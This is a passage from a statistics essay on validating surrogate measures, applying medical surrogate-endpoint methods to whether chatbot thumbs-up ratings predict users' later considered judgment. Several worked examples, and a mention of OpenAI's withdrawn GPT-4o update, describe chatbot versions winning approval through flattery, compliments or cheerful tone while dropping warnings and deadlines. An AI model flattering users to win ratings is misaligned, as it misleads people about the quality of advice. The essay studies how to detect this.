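A statistically non-significant adjusted effect does not show that the fourth criterion is met, because the study may be too small to detect a remaining effect. Researchers often treat it as if it did. Wang, Sandrock and colleagues (2011), in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, made this mistake with natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis. Among 856 patients with complete data, the drug reduced the rate of lasting disability by 39% (p = 0.001). After adjustment for relapses in the first year, the reduction was 9% (p = 0.55), and they concluded that the relapse count was a valid surrogate. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the adjusted effect from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a quarter, which means that much of the drug's benefit could have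 come from something other than fewer relapses. They acknowledge that another drug, glatiramer acetate, reduced relapses without a demonstrated effect on disability over two years, and they recommend that major trials keep measuring disability directly.

It is better to decide in advance how large a remaining effect would be tolerable, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. With 1,000 users per arm in the worked example, the margin of error on the adjusted effect is about 3.8 points, almost half of the total effect. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 users per arm.

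A larger sample doesn't remove bias from common causes, which are factors that affect both the rating and the later judgment. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable, but not the liked answers in each, because users rate after the intervention and it can change which answers they like. *Incorporating baseline covariates to validate surrogate endpoints with a constant biomarker* (2021) warns that conditioning on the surrogate, here the rating, distorts the estimated treatment effect for this reason.

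Suppose half of users ask easy questions and half ask hard ones. Whichever version of the AI they use, they later endorse 80% of the answers to easy questions and 40% of the answers to hard ones. The new version differs only in being more charming, which raises its thumbs-up rate from 70% to 90% on easy questions and from 30% to 50% on hard ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers liked at once | 50% | 70% |
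| Liked answers endorsed later | 68% | 66% |
| Disliked answers endorsed later | 52% | 47% |
| All answers endorsed later | 60% | 60% |

The new version appears to do harm that the ratings miss, among both liked and disliked answers, but it hasn't changed anyone's considered judgment. The apparent harm arises because the new version's charm moved some hard questions into the liked group and left mostly hard questions in the disliked group. The same error can also hide a real effect. If the new version had improved endorsement by three points for both kinds of question, the adjusted effect would have been close to zero. The rating would then seem to explain the entire gain, although it explained none of it.

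The team can fix the problem in this example by recording each question's difficulty beforehand and comparing answers to equally difficult questions. It can't record everything, such as how cheerful or forgiving a user is. Common causes also matter more for ratings than for many medical surrogates. A virus measured as a surrogate can itself kill the patient, but pressing a rating button rarely changes what someone thinks a month later, except through anchoring. The rating and the later judgment both depend mostly on the answer and the person reading it. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) point out in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that a surrogate need not cause the true endpoint, so the rating can still qualify as one, but "explained" should not be read as "caused".

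Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different comparison, which Weir and Taylor describe. Among people whose surrogate would have the same value under either treatment, the treatment must have no effect on the true endpoint. Staying within this group, called a principal stratum, avoids comparing different kinds of people, but in a drug trial nobody can observe who belongs to it. A chatbot team can get closer to identifying the group because the same person can rate both versions' answers to the same question. However, the first rating may influence the second, and the user can still act on only one piece of advice.

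Random error in the rating causes the opposite problem by making a good surrogate look incomplete. Freedman and colleagues suspected this had happened in the cholestyramine trial, where the analysis used a single cholesterol reading per man. If users in the worked example pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, an adjusted effect of almost three points would appear, and the proportion explained would fall from 1 to about 0.64.

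These estimates are very imprecise when the total effect is small. Freedman and colleagues advise that the total effect should be at least four times its standard error. At that ratio, by their most favourable figures, a study has about a 92% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters. Reaching that ratio takes about 1,150 considered ratings per arm for an eight-point gain in endorsement, and about 77,000 for a one-point gain, which is more typical of a routine update.

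Buyse and Molenberghs object that anyone with such clear evidence on the true endpoint no longer needs a surrogate. Their objection matters less for a company that changes its product every week, since one expensive study might support many later decisions. But those decisions would depend on the new changes behaving like the one the company studied.

### Simulated participants

Some companies want to replace people in experiments with a language model that predicts how people would respond. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, a paper from Spotify (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), treats the model's prediction as a surrogate for the human response and examines when it can recover the treatment's effect on people. The predictions don't have to match people's responses exactly, because researchers can calibrate them. Researchers use past data to learn what human response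 goes with each prediction, apply that relationship to the predictions for a new experiment, and compare the averages of the two arms.

This works under two conditions. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's fourth criterion after accounting for characteristics measured beforehand. The second, comparability, is that predictions and human responses have the same relationship in the new experiment as in the old data. In the worked example, calibration would assign 0.8 to each thumbs-up and 0.4 to each thumbs-down. If those rates also held for a third version with 60% thumbs-up, its endorsement rate would be 64%.

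Persson and colleagues tested the method on headlines from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times to predict each headline's click rate and averaged its answers.

| Method | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
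|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest calibration | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees calibration | −0.072 | 62% |

The random forest and boosted trees are machine-learning methods that can fit curved relationships. The paper's abstract describes such calibration as closing the gap, because the remaining differences from the human effect were not statistically significant. As in the natalizumab study, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of a match. For the random forest, the 95% confidence interval runs from overshooting the human effect by about a fifth to missing more than four fifths of it. The calibrated estimates are probably better than the raw ones, but the data don't show that they match the human effect.

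The researchers also devised a check that can reject surrogacy. They calibrated the predictions on the earliest 80% of the tests and compared predicted with actual click rates in the rest. Linear calibration failed because its prediction of the overall level of clicks was off by 3.8 standard errors, while the other two methods passed. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for general readers, presents the 3.8 as the distance from the human effect, but the paper gives that distance as 2.3 standard errors. A method can predict the overall level well and still get the difference between two headlines wrong, so passing this check is limited evidence for surrogacy.

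Averaging repeated predictions is a more reliable improvement. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and this noise shrinks the estimated effect. With linear calibration, and if surrogacy holds for the model's average answer, the share of the true effect recovered is:

share = signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ number of predictions)

The signal is the variation in the model's average answers that remains after adjusting for characteristics measured beforehand. In a deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, using one prediction per person gave an estimate of about 0.02, while averaging 200 per person gave 0.28. On the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few predictions. Averaging can't recover any part of the effect that the surrogate misses, because all the predictions miss it.

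Upworthy was also an easy test because the changes were short pieces of text, the outcome was a click, and thousands of similar experiments were available for calibration. A newer model might predict clicks better than GPT-4o mini, but Spotify points out that a company would still need human data to calibrate it and to check it after each model update. Past data can't show that either condition holds for an unfamiliar kind of change, which is the kind a company would most like to avoid testing on its users.

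Persson and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated responses alongside human experiments. Spotify suggests using them to discard weak ideas before testing the rest on people. *Quantitative science methods for biomarker validation* (2007) similarly suggests that cancer prevention researchers may have to settle for using surrogates to choose which treatments go on to large trials. Those trials would still use the traditional outcomes to judge whether the treatments work.

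## How a quick rating can rise while considered judgment falls

Changing one number in the earlier thumbs-up example reverses its result. The new version still raises approval from 50% to 70%, and users of both versions still endorse 40% of the answers they disliked. But users of the new version endorse only 65% of the answers they liked, instead of 80%, because they liked some of them for their flattery.

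| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers liked at once | 500 | 700 |
| Liked answers endorsed later | 400 (80%) | 455 (65%) |
| Answers disliked at once | 500 | 300 |
| Disliked answers endorsed later | 200 (40%) | 120 (40%) |
| All answers endorsed later | 600 (60%) | 575 (57.5%) |

Approval rises by 20 points while endorsement falls by 2.5. In both arms, users endorse the answers they liked much more often than the ones they disliked, so a team that checked only whether thumbs-up predicts endorsement would find that it does and ship the worse version.

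Flattery that changed only the ratings would not have this effect. Suppose the new version gave the same advice as the old one but added compliments that turned 200 dislikes into likes. If users later endorsed 40% of those 200 answers, as they do other disliked answers, the endorsement rate for liked answers would fall to 68.6%, but total endorsement would stay at 60%. A rate of 65% for liked answers means that the advice itself has become worse for some users, perhaps because compliments have replaced warnings.

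Chen, Geng and Jia named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). In their definition, a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They showed that the paradox can happen even when a surrogate meets the formal definitions that statisticians had proposed by then.

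Later writers often require only a positive association between the surrogate and the true endpoint. This looser requirement suits ratings better, because pressing the rating button has little effect in itself. The first impression behind the rating can have more effect, because people tend to follow advice they like. In the cases below, "liking" an answer means having a favourable first impression of it.

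### Where the paradox comes from

A treatment can move a surrogate and an outcome in opposite directions even when the two are positively associated. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele showed this in 2013 and traced it to three possible sources: an effect that bypasses the surrogate, common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and a treatment that improves the surrogate in people whose outcomes don't improve as a result.

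A new version's effect on considered judgment bypasses the rating when users don't notice it at first. Suppose the new version gives tenants shorter answers about disputes with their landlords. Tenants like these answers more, but they leave out the deadline for an appeal. If the endorsement rates for liked and disliked answers stayed the same, the 20-point rise in approval would add eight points to endorsement. But the missing deadline lowers both rates by 12 points, so overall endorsement falls by four. The drugs in the arrhythmia trial probably killed patients through an effect that bypassed the arrhythmia measurements in a similar way.

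A good first impression can lower later endorsement yet appear to raise it when another factor, such as question difficulty, affects both. In the earlier example, half of all questions are hard, and a more charming version raises approval from 70% to 90% on easy questions and from 30% to 50% on hard ones. Suppose that people who like an answer are less likely to check it, and that this lowers the chance they later endorse it from 90% to 80% on easy questions and from 50% to 40% on hard ones. The more charming version then reduces overall endorsement from 65% to 63%. Across all questions, users still endorse liked answers more often than disliked ones, because a larger share of the liked answers are to easy questions.

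*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces Chen and colleagues' example of a hypothetical drug that suppresses an irregular heartbeat in the wrong patients. For 70% of patients, suppression hardly matters: 99% survive with it and 98% without it. The other 30% all die without suppression, but 98% of them survive with it. The drug raises suppression from 2% to 99% in the larger group but lowers it from 98% to 79% in the smaller one. Overall, suppression rises from 31% to 93%, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

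In this example, the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate, and suppression helps both groups. Yin and colleagues attribute the loss in survival to the unmeasured difference between the groups. Without such a difference, the effect on survival would be the product of the two average effects, a gain of about 19 points instead of a loss of five.

A cheerful new tone could have the same effect in a chatbot. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users ask what to cook, and 60% of them later endorse the answer, whether or not they liked it at first. The other 200 ask about a symptom that needs a doctor. Those who like the answer see a doctor, and 90% of them later endorse the advice. Those who don't like it stay home, and 40% of them later endorse it. The new tone raises initial approval from 45% to 75% among users asking about cooking, but lowers it from 70% to 50% among those asking about symptoms.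 Overall approval rises from 50% to 70%, while the number of users who later endorse their answer falls from 630 to 610.

| | Missing deadline | Less checking | Tone wrong for symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% |
| Liked answers endorsed later | 80% → 68% | 68% → 66% | 68% → 64% |
| Disliked answers endorsed later | 40% → 28% | 62% → 57% | 58% → 53% |
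| All answers endorsed later | 60% → 56% | 65% → 63% | 63% → 61% |

The last two cases look almost the same in these totals. In one, the team should make answers easier to check, and in the other it should stop the AI from sounding cheerful when someone asks about a symptom.

### Conditions that rule it out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. With S for the quick rating and T for considered judgment, they are:

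1. In each arm, P(T > t | S = s) rises with s.
2. P(S > s) is at least as high for the new version as for the old one, at every s.
3. P(T > t | S = s) is at least as high for the new version as for the old one, at every s.

With a thumbs-up button, this means that users endorse liked answers more often than disliked ones, and that the new version gets at least as many likes as the old one. It also means that users endorse the new version's liked answers at least as often as the old version's liked answers, and likewise for disliked answers.

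The thumbs-up example shows why this is enough. Users endorse 60% of the old version's answers. If we switch to the new version's ratings but keep the old endorsement rates, the total rises to 68%, because more answers fall into the group that users endorse more often. Switching to the new endorsement rates as well can't lower that total if the third condition holds. In the reversed example the condition fails, and this second switch lowers the total from 68% to 57.5%.

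The second condition is stricter when a scale has more than two ratings. The earlier three-point example doesn't meet it, because the share of answers rated at least "fair" fell from 90% to 70%.

A paired study can check all three conditions, because they concern proportions that a team can count and none is about causes. Random error makes the check approximate, and a failed condition does not prove harm. For example, compliments that turn dislikes into likes break the third condition even if nobody's considered judgment changes.

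A more serious limitation is that the conditions would be most useful for the next version, but the team has only quick ratings for it. With those, the team can check the second condition but must assume the other two still hold. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) raise this objection to earlier work and consider it unlikely that the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same from one study to the next.

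They ask instead how much that relationship would have to change before the treatment did harm. They take the relationship from the earlier study, generate many altered versions within a chosen distance of it, and calculate the treatment's effect on the true endpoint under each. They call the share of harmful results the resilience probability, even though a higher value means less resilience.

In the unreversed thumbs-up example, the chance that endorsement falls depends heavily on how much approval rises. Suppose a team expects the next version's two endorsement rates to vary independently around 80% and 40%, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, while the current version's rates stay fixed. If the next version raises approval from 50% to 70%, the chance that endorsement falls is about 2%. If it raises approval only from 50% to 52%, the chance is about 41%.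 Most product changes produce small gains, so a modest shift in what a thumbs-up means can make endorsement fall even as approval rises. The five-point figure is a guess, though, and the team can't check it with a single past study.

Yin and colleagues looked for a guarantee against the paradox that holds for any unmeasured common cause. Their criterion applies to yes-or-no outcomes and requires the surrogate's effect on the true endpoint to exceed a threshold. Researchers can calculate this threshold from paired data on the old treatment and surrogate data on the new one. If the effect is below the threshold, some combination of unmeasured causes would fit the same data and produce the paradox, so no analysis of those data could rule it out.

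The threshold is very hard to reach. In the thumbs-up example, even if the version affected considered judgment only through users' first impressions, liking an answer would have to raise the chance of endorsing it by more than 70 percentage points. Given the old version's figures, the effect can be at most 70 points.

Blood pressure also falls far short of ruling out the paradox. Yin and colleagues considered more intensive treatment for people with diabetes and assumed that normal blood pressure raises ten-year survival by 1.35 points. That effect would have had to be about 69 points to exclude the paradox. Their data allowed anything from a 33-point fall in survival to a 17-point rise, and they recommended that researchers developing such treatments also record long-term deaths. The trials supporting blood pressure still make it a reasonable measure to rely on, though that is a much lower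 standard than a guarantee from one set of data.

### Comparing the same person under both versions

The principal stratum mentioned earlier, of people whose surrogate would be the same under either treatment, is part of principal stratification, a wider approach that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002. It groups people by the surrogate values they would have under each treatment. With a thumbs-up button there are four groups: users who would like both versions' answers, users who would like neither, users who would like only the new version's, and users who would like only the old version's.

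A person's group does not depend on which version they actually get. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the difficulty of finding surrogates, compares group membership to a characteristic recorded before the trial, so random assignment still makes the two arms comparable within each group.

Under the requirement that Weir and Taylor call causal necessity, a treatment can affect the true endpoint only where it affects the surrogate. Checking this would expose a missing deadline that harmed people who would have liked both answers. A second requirement is that the surrogate predict the true endpoint well in a future study that measures only the surrogate.

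Causal necessity alone is too easy to meet. A version that is more charming but changes nobody's considered judgment meets it, even though its higher rating is no evidence of improvement. *Hard, harder, hardest* therefore adds a check for an effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate does change. *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, by Gilbert and Hudgens, extends the idea to surrogates with many values by measuring how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome.

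Nobody can observe these groups directly, because each user in an ordinary experiment gets only one version. A common partial solution is to assume that the treatment never makes the surrogate worse. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* uses this assumption for telecare, with survival as the intermediate outcome. Anyone who survives without telecare would then also survive with it, and anyone who dies despite telecare would also die without it. Those who survive with telecare and those who die without it remain mixtures of people whose survival depends on telecare and people whose survival does not.

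In the reversed thumbs-up example, the same assumption means everyone who would like the old version's answer would also like the new version's. Of every 1,000 users, 500 would then like either answer, 300 would like neither, and 200 would like only the new one. The table gives two sets of endorsement rates that fit the data equally well.

| Users | Number | Endorse the old version's answer | Endorse the new version's answer, possibility A | Endorse the new version's answer, possibility B |
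|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like either answer | 500 | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Won over by the new version | 200 | 40% | 27.5% | 65% |
| Would like neither answer | 300 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All users | 1,000 | 60% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

Under possibility A, the new version harms only the users whose ratings it raises. The rating meets causal necessity because considered judgment changes only where the rating changes, but the two move in opposite directions. Principal stratification therefore does not exclude the paradox, and the team would still have to check the direction of the effect.

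Under possibility B, the new version better serves the users it wins over but harms those who would have liked either answer. Those users would give both versions the same quick rating, so even a perfect record of every user's ratings under both versions would not show the harm. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes an extreme case in which a treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse and a better surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment still harms some people. This can happen even when the average effect is good.

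The assumption that nobody is put off is also doubtful for a chatbot, since almost any change of tone will annoy someone. Without that assumption, the same approval figures could come from a version that wins over 20% of users and puts off none, or from one that wins over 50% and puts off 30%.

A team could have users rate both versions' answers to the same question, then randomly choose one answer to leave on the screen and ask users about it four weeks later. The team could then see which group each user belongs to and make a randomised comparison within each group. But users would have read both answers, so the results would be less reliable as a guide to people who see only one, as nearly all users do.

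*Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reviews 88 papers on methods for validating surrogates. The reviewers concluded that principal stratification may be among the most suitable methods in theory because it deals with causes, but that methods that pool many trials were ahead in practice, mainly because they are easier to compute and interpret. For most developers, principal stratification is probably more useful for identifying who might be harmed than for producing a number.

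### Checks a developer can make

The most useful precaution is to measure whatever could raise approval without improving the advice. For each version, a team can record how long the answers are, how often they praise the user or endorse the user's plan, and how confidently they state claims. Whoever scores the answers should not know which version produced them or how users rated them. If approval and flattery rise together, as may have happened with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, the team should find out how much of the gain in approval comes from flattery.

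To test how much compliments contribute to the rise in approval, the team can give a third group of users the old version's advice with compliments added. If approval is 50% for the old version, 64% for the old version with compliments and 70% for the new version, compliments alone can produce 14 points of the 20-point rise. The team can test length the same way, by padding the old answers without adding content. Comparing equally flattering answers from the two versions would not isolate the effect of compliments, because the new version may flatter people on different kinds of question.

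The team needs a different test for confidence, because removing a justified "probably" changes the advice. They can check a sample of firmly stated claims from each version and compare the share that are correct. If the new version makes more firm claims and a smaller share of them are correct, users may be approving of unjustified certainty.

Other checks follow from the causes of the paradox. Reviewers can look for missing warnings and deadlines, since users rarely notice these omissions at first. Product logs may show whether people are opening the sources less often, which would suggest that they are checking less. Breaking approval down by topic can reveal, for example, that it rose for recipes but fell for symptoms. The breakdown should include topics with few users, because a large fall there hardly affects overall approval.

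Finally, the team can ask for considered judgments of a small random sample of liked answers from each version. With about 140 answers per version, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in endorsement from 80% to 65%. Detecting the overall fall from 60% to 57.5% would take about 6,100 per version. Harmless compliments can also lower endorsement of liked answers, so if the small sample shows a fall, the team has reason to run the larger comparison before release.

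## Testing the ratings across many experiments

A paired study of one new version gives a team one ratio of the effect on considered judgment to the effect on quick ratings, such as the 0.4 in the first thumbs-up example. To find out whether that ratio holds for other versions, the team must measure both effects for many versions. Biostatisticians do this for drugs by collecting trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint, then checking whether the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint. If it does, they say the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy.

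### One point per experiment

Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published a method for this in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) published another in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Both methods treat each trial as a point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate along the bottom and its effect on the true endpoint up the side. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* that Daniels and Hughes model the treatment effects themselves, while Buyse and colleagues extend Prentice's ideas to many trials. Burzykowski, who helped develop the second method, describes it as having two stages. Researchers first analyse data from individual patients to estimate both effects in each trial and the link between the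 endpoints within trials. They then fit a line to the effects.

In this invented example, a company has measured both effects for eight past changes to a chatbot, in percentage points.

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on thumbs-up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Effect on considered approval | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

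The best-fitting line is:

predicted effect on considered approval = 0.49 × effect on thumbs-up − 0.2

The trial-level R², here 0.74, is the share of the variation in the effects on the true endpoint that the line accounts for. It would be 1 if every point lay on the line and 0 if the line accounted for none of the variation.

*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) describes two objections that Gail and others raised to judging a surrogate by this R². The first is that nobody knows how far below 1 it can acceptably fall. The second is that, unless R² is exactly 1, the prediction for a new trial stays uncertain however many patients enrol, whereas a direct measurement of the true endpoint gets more precise with every patient.

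Burzykowski and Buyse responded in 2006 with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint with a stated confidence. If a ninth change raises thumbs-up by three points, the line predicts a gain of about 1.3 points in considered approval, with a 95% prediction interval from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 3.3. A larger rise in thumbs-up moves the interval up, and its lower end reaches zero at a rise of about 4.5 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. Four of the eight past changes raised thumbs-up by more than that, so the company could have skipped the considered ratings for perhaps half of its changes.

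Bujkiewicz and colleagues also recommend hiding each trial's effect on the true endpoint in turn, predicting it from the surrogate and the other trials, and checking whether the hidden value falls inside the prediction interval. The company could do this with its eight changes before relying on the line for a ninth.

### How strong the relationship has to be

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefit of new drugs, is unusual in setting numerical standards. In its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), IQWiG accepts a surrogate as valid if reliable studies show a correlation between the two sets of effects with a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is at least 0.85 (R² of 0.72). It rejects the surrogate if the correlation is 0.7 or lower (R² of 0.49).

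Validity is unclear between the two limits, but a company can still rely on the surrogate threshold effect. If the whole 95% confidence interval for a drug's effect on the surrogate lies beyond the threshold, IQWiG may accept this as proof of an effect on patients. If only the 80% interval lies beyond it, the result is at most an "indication". Less reliable validation studies weaken these conclusions.

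The correlation across the eight changes to the chatbot is 0.86, but it doesn't meet IQWiG's standard because its confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.97. Even the correlation of 0.95 that Han and colleagues found across ten versions of Meta's chatbot would fall short, because its interval would be about 0.80 to 0.99.

IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the agency's figures arbitrary. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review of validation studies, counted progression-free survival as a valid surrogate if the trial-level R² was at least 0.6, a correlation of about 0.77. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has no threshold. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 of NICE's cancer appraisals, which discussed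 37 surrogates. The appraisals gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only six of the 37, and the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.95.

Drug companies object that good surrogates can rarely meet the German standard. Gillhaus, Goertz and colleagues, who worked at Pfizer and a medical services firm, simulated the test in *Surrogatvalidierung durch Korrelation und Surrogate Threshold Effect* (2017). With five trials and a true correlation of 0.9, a surrogate passed less than 6% of the time. An 80% chance of passing required a true correlation of 0.95 and at least 25 trials. By the usual formula for a correlation's confidence interval, a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.9 would need about 170 trials for the same chance.

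The surrogate threshold effect is easier to use with few trials. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) found that it had the better chance of success in every scenario they simulated. But with five trials of 1,000 patients each and a drug that cut the rates of progression and death by 30%, the chance of meeting IQWiG's standard for proof was only about 40%. Buch and Schönstein, who both work for Boehringer Ingelheim, and Gillhaus and colleagues raise the possibility of a looser comparison that uses a best estimate instead of the cautious end of an interval.

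The companies' arithmetic is sound, but they have an obvious interest in a lower standard, which would also accept more bad surrogates. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) simulated the validation of surrogates whose true quality was known. The procedure fully validated about 5% of surrogates with a true trial-level association of 0.3 and about a quarter of those with 0.65. It failed to validate between a quarter and a half of those with 0.95. With a modest number of trials, any threshold will result in some bad surrogates being accepted and some good ones rejected. A company that makes many small changes can reduce both errors by collecting results from more experiments.

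### Why one level can't replace the other

In October 2026, Schultzberg applied trial-level surrogacy to the problem of deciding which product changes a team can release based on an offline evaluation, without first running an A/B test on users. In an offline evaluation, an AI judge usually scores the system's answers to a fixed set of tasks. The surrogate effect is the change in the evaluation score, and the true effect is the change in an online metric that a large enough A/B test would find. In the paper's main example, a customer support assistant, the judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The online metric is the share of problems resolved without a hand-off to a human or a repeat contact within seven days.

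Schultzberg proves that neither individual-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other by constructing two cases, each with only one of them. In the case with only individual-level surrogacy, every change tested raises the surrogate by one or two units. Each person's outcome is their surrogate value times a multiplier fixed within the experiment, plus noise unrelated to the arm. People with the same surrogate value therefore have the same expected outcome in both arms, as Prentice's fourth criterion requires. But the multiplier differs between experiments, so the same rise in the surrogate can produce different changes in the outcome.

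| Effect on the surrogate | Exchange rate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | ½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so a change that raises the surrogate by two units is no more likely to help than one that raises it by one, and each has a 50% chance of doing harm. A team could run a perfect Prentice analysis on every past change and still be unable to predict whether the next one will help.

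A thumbs-up seems very unlikely to predict disapproval as often as approval. Milder variation is much more plausible. In the earlier examples, versions that cited sources and versions that left out warnings had the same rise in thumbs-up but very different gains in endorsement.

In the opposite case, every change affects the surrogate and the outcome by exactly the same amount, but each person's surrogate value and outcome also contain noise that is unrelated between the two. Within an arm, someone's surrogate value carries no information about their outcome. Prentice's criterion fails because the arm still predicts the outcome among people with the same surrogate value. Yet the difference between the arms on the surrogate exactly predicts the difference on the outcome.

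A user's mood and habits may make their thumbs-up a poor guide to what they will think in a month, but these effects average out over thousands of users, so the ratings may still identify the better version. The level of agreement between quick and considered ratings therefore isn't enough to decide whether quick ratings can be used to compare versions.

An offline evaluation usually can't test individual-level surrogacy, because the judge scores answers and the A/B test measures users. A team studying thumbs-up ratings can test surrogacy at both the individual and experiment levels, since the same user can give a quick rating and a considered one.

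### How noise hides a relationship

Experiments measure effects with error, which makes the relationship between two sets of effects look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects of past changes on the evaluation score have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two percentage points), and measurement error adds a variance of 1. The true effects on the share of resolved problems have a variance of only 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3 points), and error adds another 0.09. The reliability of each set of effects is the share of its observed variance that is real:

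reliability of the score effects = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

reliability of the online effects = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

The R² that the team observes is the true R² multiplied by both reliabilities. If the true R² is 0.6, the team sees:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that took 0.24 at face value would probably abandon a fairly informative evaluation. Collecting more past changes wouldn't help, because the estimate would become more precise but stay around 0.24.

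Each experiment comes with standard errors, so the team can correct for noise by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance for each type of effect. This reduces the variance of the score effects from 5 to 4 and that of the online effects from 0.18 to 0.09. The covariance, which measures how much the two effects move together, is about 0.465 and needs no correction as long as the two sets of errors are unrelated. The corrected R² is then 0.465² ÷ (4 × 0.09), or about 0.6.

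Schultzberg tested the correction on simulated records of 200 changes in which the true R² was 0.5 and noise was as large as the real variation. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17, so a corrected R² of 0.5 suggests a true value somewhere between a third and two thirds.

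The same reasoning weakens one objection to IQWiG's standard, which is that enrolling more patients in each trial doesn't help a surrogate to pass. Larger trials measure effects with less noise, which brings the measured correlation closer to the true one. Gillhaus and colleagues base the objection on the fact that the width of the confidence interval depends only on the correlation and the number of trials, but their simulation held the correlation between the measured effects fixed.

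The assumption of unrelated errors is likely to fail for quick and considered ratings. If the new version's users happen to be unusually cheerful, both its quick and its considered ratings will be too high, and this chance difference will look like a relationship between the two. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated R² from its true value of 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98.

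When the same users give both ratings, the errors correlate about as strongly as the ratings do within an arm, which is about 0.4 in the first thumbs-up example. The simplest solution is to estimate the two effects from different users in the same experiment. The team could also estimate the covariance of the errors by bootstrapping (resampling its users thousands of times) and subtract it from the covariance of the estimated effects. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that this requires data on individuals, which a paired study provides.

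### Ship, test or kill

A team can't decide what to do with a particular change from a corrected R² alone. Schultzberg's rule uses the record of past changes to estimate the risk for each new one. The team ships the change if it has at most a 10% chance of failing to improve the online metric, drops it if it has at most a 10% chance of improving the metric, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

Working out the risk takes two steps. The average past change raised the evaluation score by 0.5 points and the share of resolved problems by 0.05 points. The slope of the line is the covariance divided by the variance of the measured score effects, 0.465 ÷ 5, or about 0.093. The prediction for a new change is therefore:

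predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (score gain − 0.5)

The formula uses 5 rather than 4 because the new change's score gain is a noisy measurement, and an unusually large gain is probably partly due to luck. True effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points.

A change that raises the score by one point has a predicted online effect of about 0.10 points. The scatter around that prediction leaves about a 33% chance that the true effect is zero or negative, so the team has to test the change. That chance falls to 10% at a gain of 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect for this example. The chance of a benefit falls to 10% at a loss of 3.02 points. The team ships any change at or above +2.94, drops any at or below −3.02 and tests the rest. Under this rule, it ships 14% of changes and drops 6% without testing them.

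So even a fairly informative evaluation replaces only one A/B test in five. A stronger relationship helps less than one might expect.

| True R² | Ships at a gain of | Changes shipped | Changes killed | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

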